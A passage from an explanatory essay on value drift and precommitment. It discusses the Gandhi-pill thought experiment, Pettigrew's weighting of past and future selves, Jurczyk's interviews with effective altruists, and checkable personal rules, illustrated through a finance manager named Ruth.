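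The line also needs to be hard to replace. At 95%, Gandhi would want to draw a new line at 90%. Alexander compares this with playing a computer game late at night. At midnight, ten more minutes seem worth it, and at 12:10 so do another ten. A player who has chosen midnight as his limit can tell himself that the real choice is between stopping now and playing until morning, because no later time would be any easier to defend. A round number or a complete ban can therefore be easier to keep to than a more finely judged limit.

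Making a large change in small steps is sometimes reasonable. Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommended this for decisions such as marriage, since a couple who first live together can still turn back. But as the thought experiment of Gandhi's pills shows, being able to stop early protects a person only if she will still want to stop when the time comes.

Gandhi also knows exactly how much each pill will change him, but nobody could have told Ruth that a morning with Dennis would make her 0.3% less honest. She could never tell when she had fallen to 95% of her present honesty, so she can't use that as her limit. She can instead limit what she does, for example by never approving more than £50 without a receipt.

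### Protecting a value or locking in a mistake

Every method of protecting good values can also protect bad ones. If Ruth had bound herself at thirty to the values she held then, she might have kept dismissing clerks over taxi fares for the rest of her career.

Richard Pettigrew proposes that people who expect to change should give some weight to what each of their selves wants, past, present and future:

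value of an option = sum of (weight of each self × value that self gives the option)

Suppose Ruth is forty and is considering a permanent rule against approving friends' claims. On a scale from 0 to 10, she rated the rule 8 and having no rule 3 when she was thirty. Today she rates them 7 and 4, and she expects to rate them 2 and 7 at fifty. If all three selves count equally, the rule has the higher average, about 5.7 to 4.7. If Ruth at fifty gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each, having no rule has the higher average, 5.25 to 4.75. If she isn't sure what she will want at fifty, she can include several possible later selves and weight them by how likely they are.

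The calculation makes the disagreement clear, but Ruth still has to choose the weights. Paul objects that it treats a person's future selves like other people whose interests she has to balance. Paul also doubts that the numbers are comparable. A 7 from Ruth at forty may not express the same strength of feeling as a 7 at fifty, much as the meaning of an honesty rating may change over a year. Another problem arises if someone else, such as Dennis, made Ruth at fifty what she is. Counting her wishes fully would then reward him, but counting them less would require a test of which influences were illegitimate.

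Members of the effective altruism movement, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, have argued for years about whether *value drift* is bad. Some fear that they will come to care less about others, and suspect that changes that feel like the result of careful thought often come from convenience or a wish for status. Others reply that someone who changes her priorities after learning more has lost nothing. One member worried that seeing extremes of wealth every day had made them less angry about inequality. Another answered that a person who worries about such a change probably still has the value, which may be true but doesn't help someone who has stopped worrying.

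For *Value Drift in the Effective Altruism Movement*, Jurczyk interviewed 17 people involved in the movement. They worried most about drift in the wider world, less about drift within the movement, and least about drift in themselves. Jurczyk suggests they may overestimate their own stability, just as people expect advertising to sway others more than themselves. The interviews can't show this, because the volunteers were unusually committed and may have been right about themselves. Jurczyk didn't interview people who had left the movement, but recommends that later researchers do.

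Jurczyk identified six things that might prevent drift, including friends who share one's values and a lack of strong competing commitments. The same things could also keep someone from discovering that she was wrong. If Ruth had spent her thirties only with strict bookkeepers, she would have been safe from Dennis but missed her sister's arguments.

Jurczyk often changed her mind about whether drift is bad, but concluded that people can be reasonably confident in their most abstract values, such as caring about the world, and less confident in concrete ones, such as which cause deserves their time. This is sensible advice about what to hold fixed, but an abstract commitment rules out very little. Ruth could promise to care about people and keep that promise, as she saw it, by signing Dennis's claims. A concrete rule would stop her, but it is also more likely to be a mistake.

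### Rules that someone else can check

A rule made in advance is most useful if other people can tell whether Ruth has kept it without relying on her present judgment. The table compares rules she might have written in January, before the lifts began.

| Rule | What someone else can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| I will stay honest | Very little, without first interpreting "honest" | Ruth may come to mean something else by the word |
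| The director, not I, will decide claims from anyone on this list of friends | The names on each form | It misses friends she makes later |
| I will approve nothing over £50 without a receipt | The amount and the receipt | It punishes people who honestly lose receipts |
| I will drop a rule only 60 days after giving my sister written reasons | The dates and the document | The reasons may be bad |
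| I will drop a rule only if my sister agrees | Whether she agreed | Her sister may be wrong, or may change too |

The rules about friends' claims and receipts work because payroll staff can apply them without knowing what Ruth values. They would work better if the payments system enforced them, because if Ruth's values change, she might see her January rules as childish and ignore them. She should keep the rules narrow so that a mistaken one does limited harm. For example, she loses almost nothing by sending Dennis's claims to the director, even if she was wrong to distrust herself.

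Ruth also needs a way to cancel the rule. A rule that expires after a year may end just when her changed self wants it gone, while a permanent one can't take account of what she might learn from the clerk. The 60-day delay is a compromise that protects her from a passing mood and gives her sister a chance to object. If Ruth had to name a new fact or argument in her written reasons, her sister could check it, but neither of them could prove that it was what really changed Ruth's mind.

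Even a perfect record would show only that Ruth had followed the rules. She might have sent all of Dennis's claims to the director for five years while thinking the practice petty. That could be enough for the firm. If she wanted to know whether she still cared about honesty, she would learn more from how she handled the claims her rules didn't cover.
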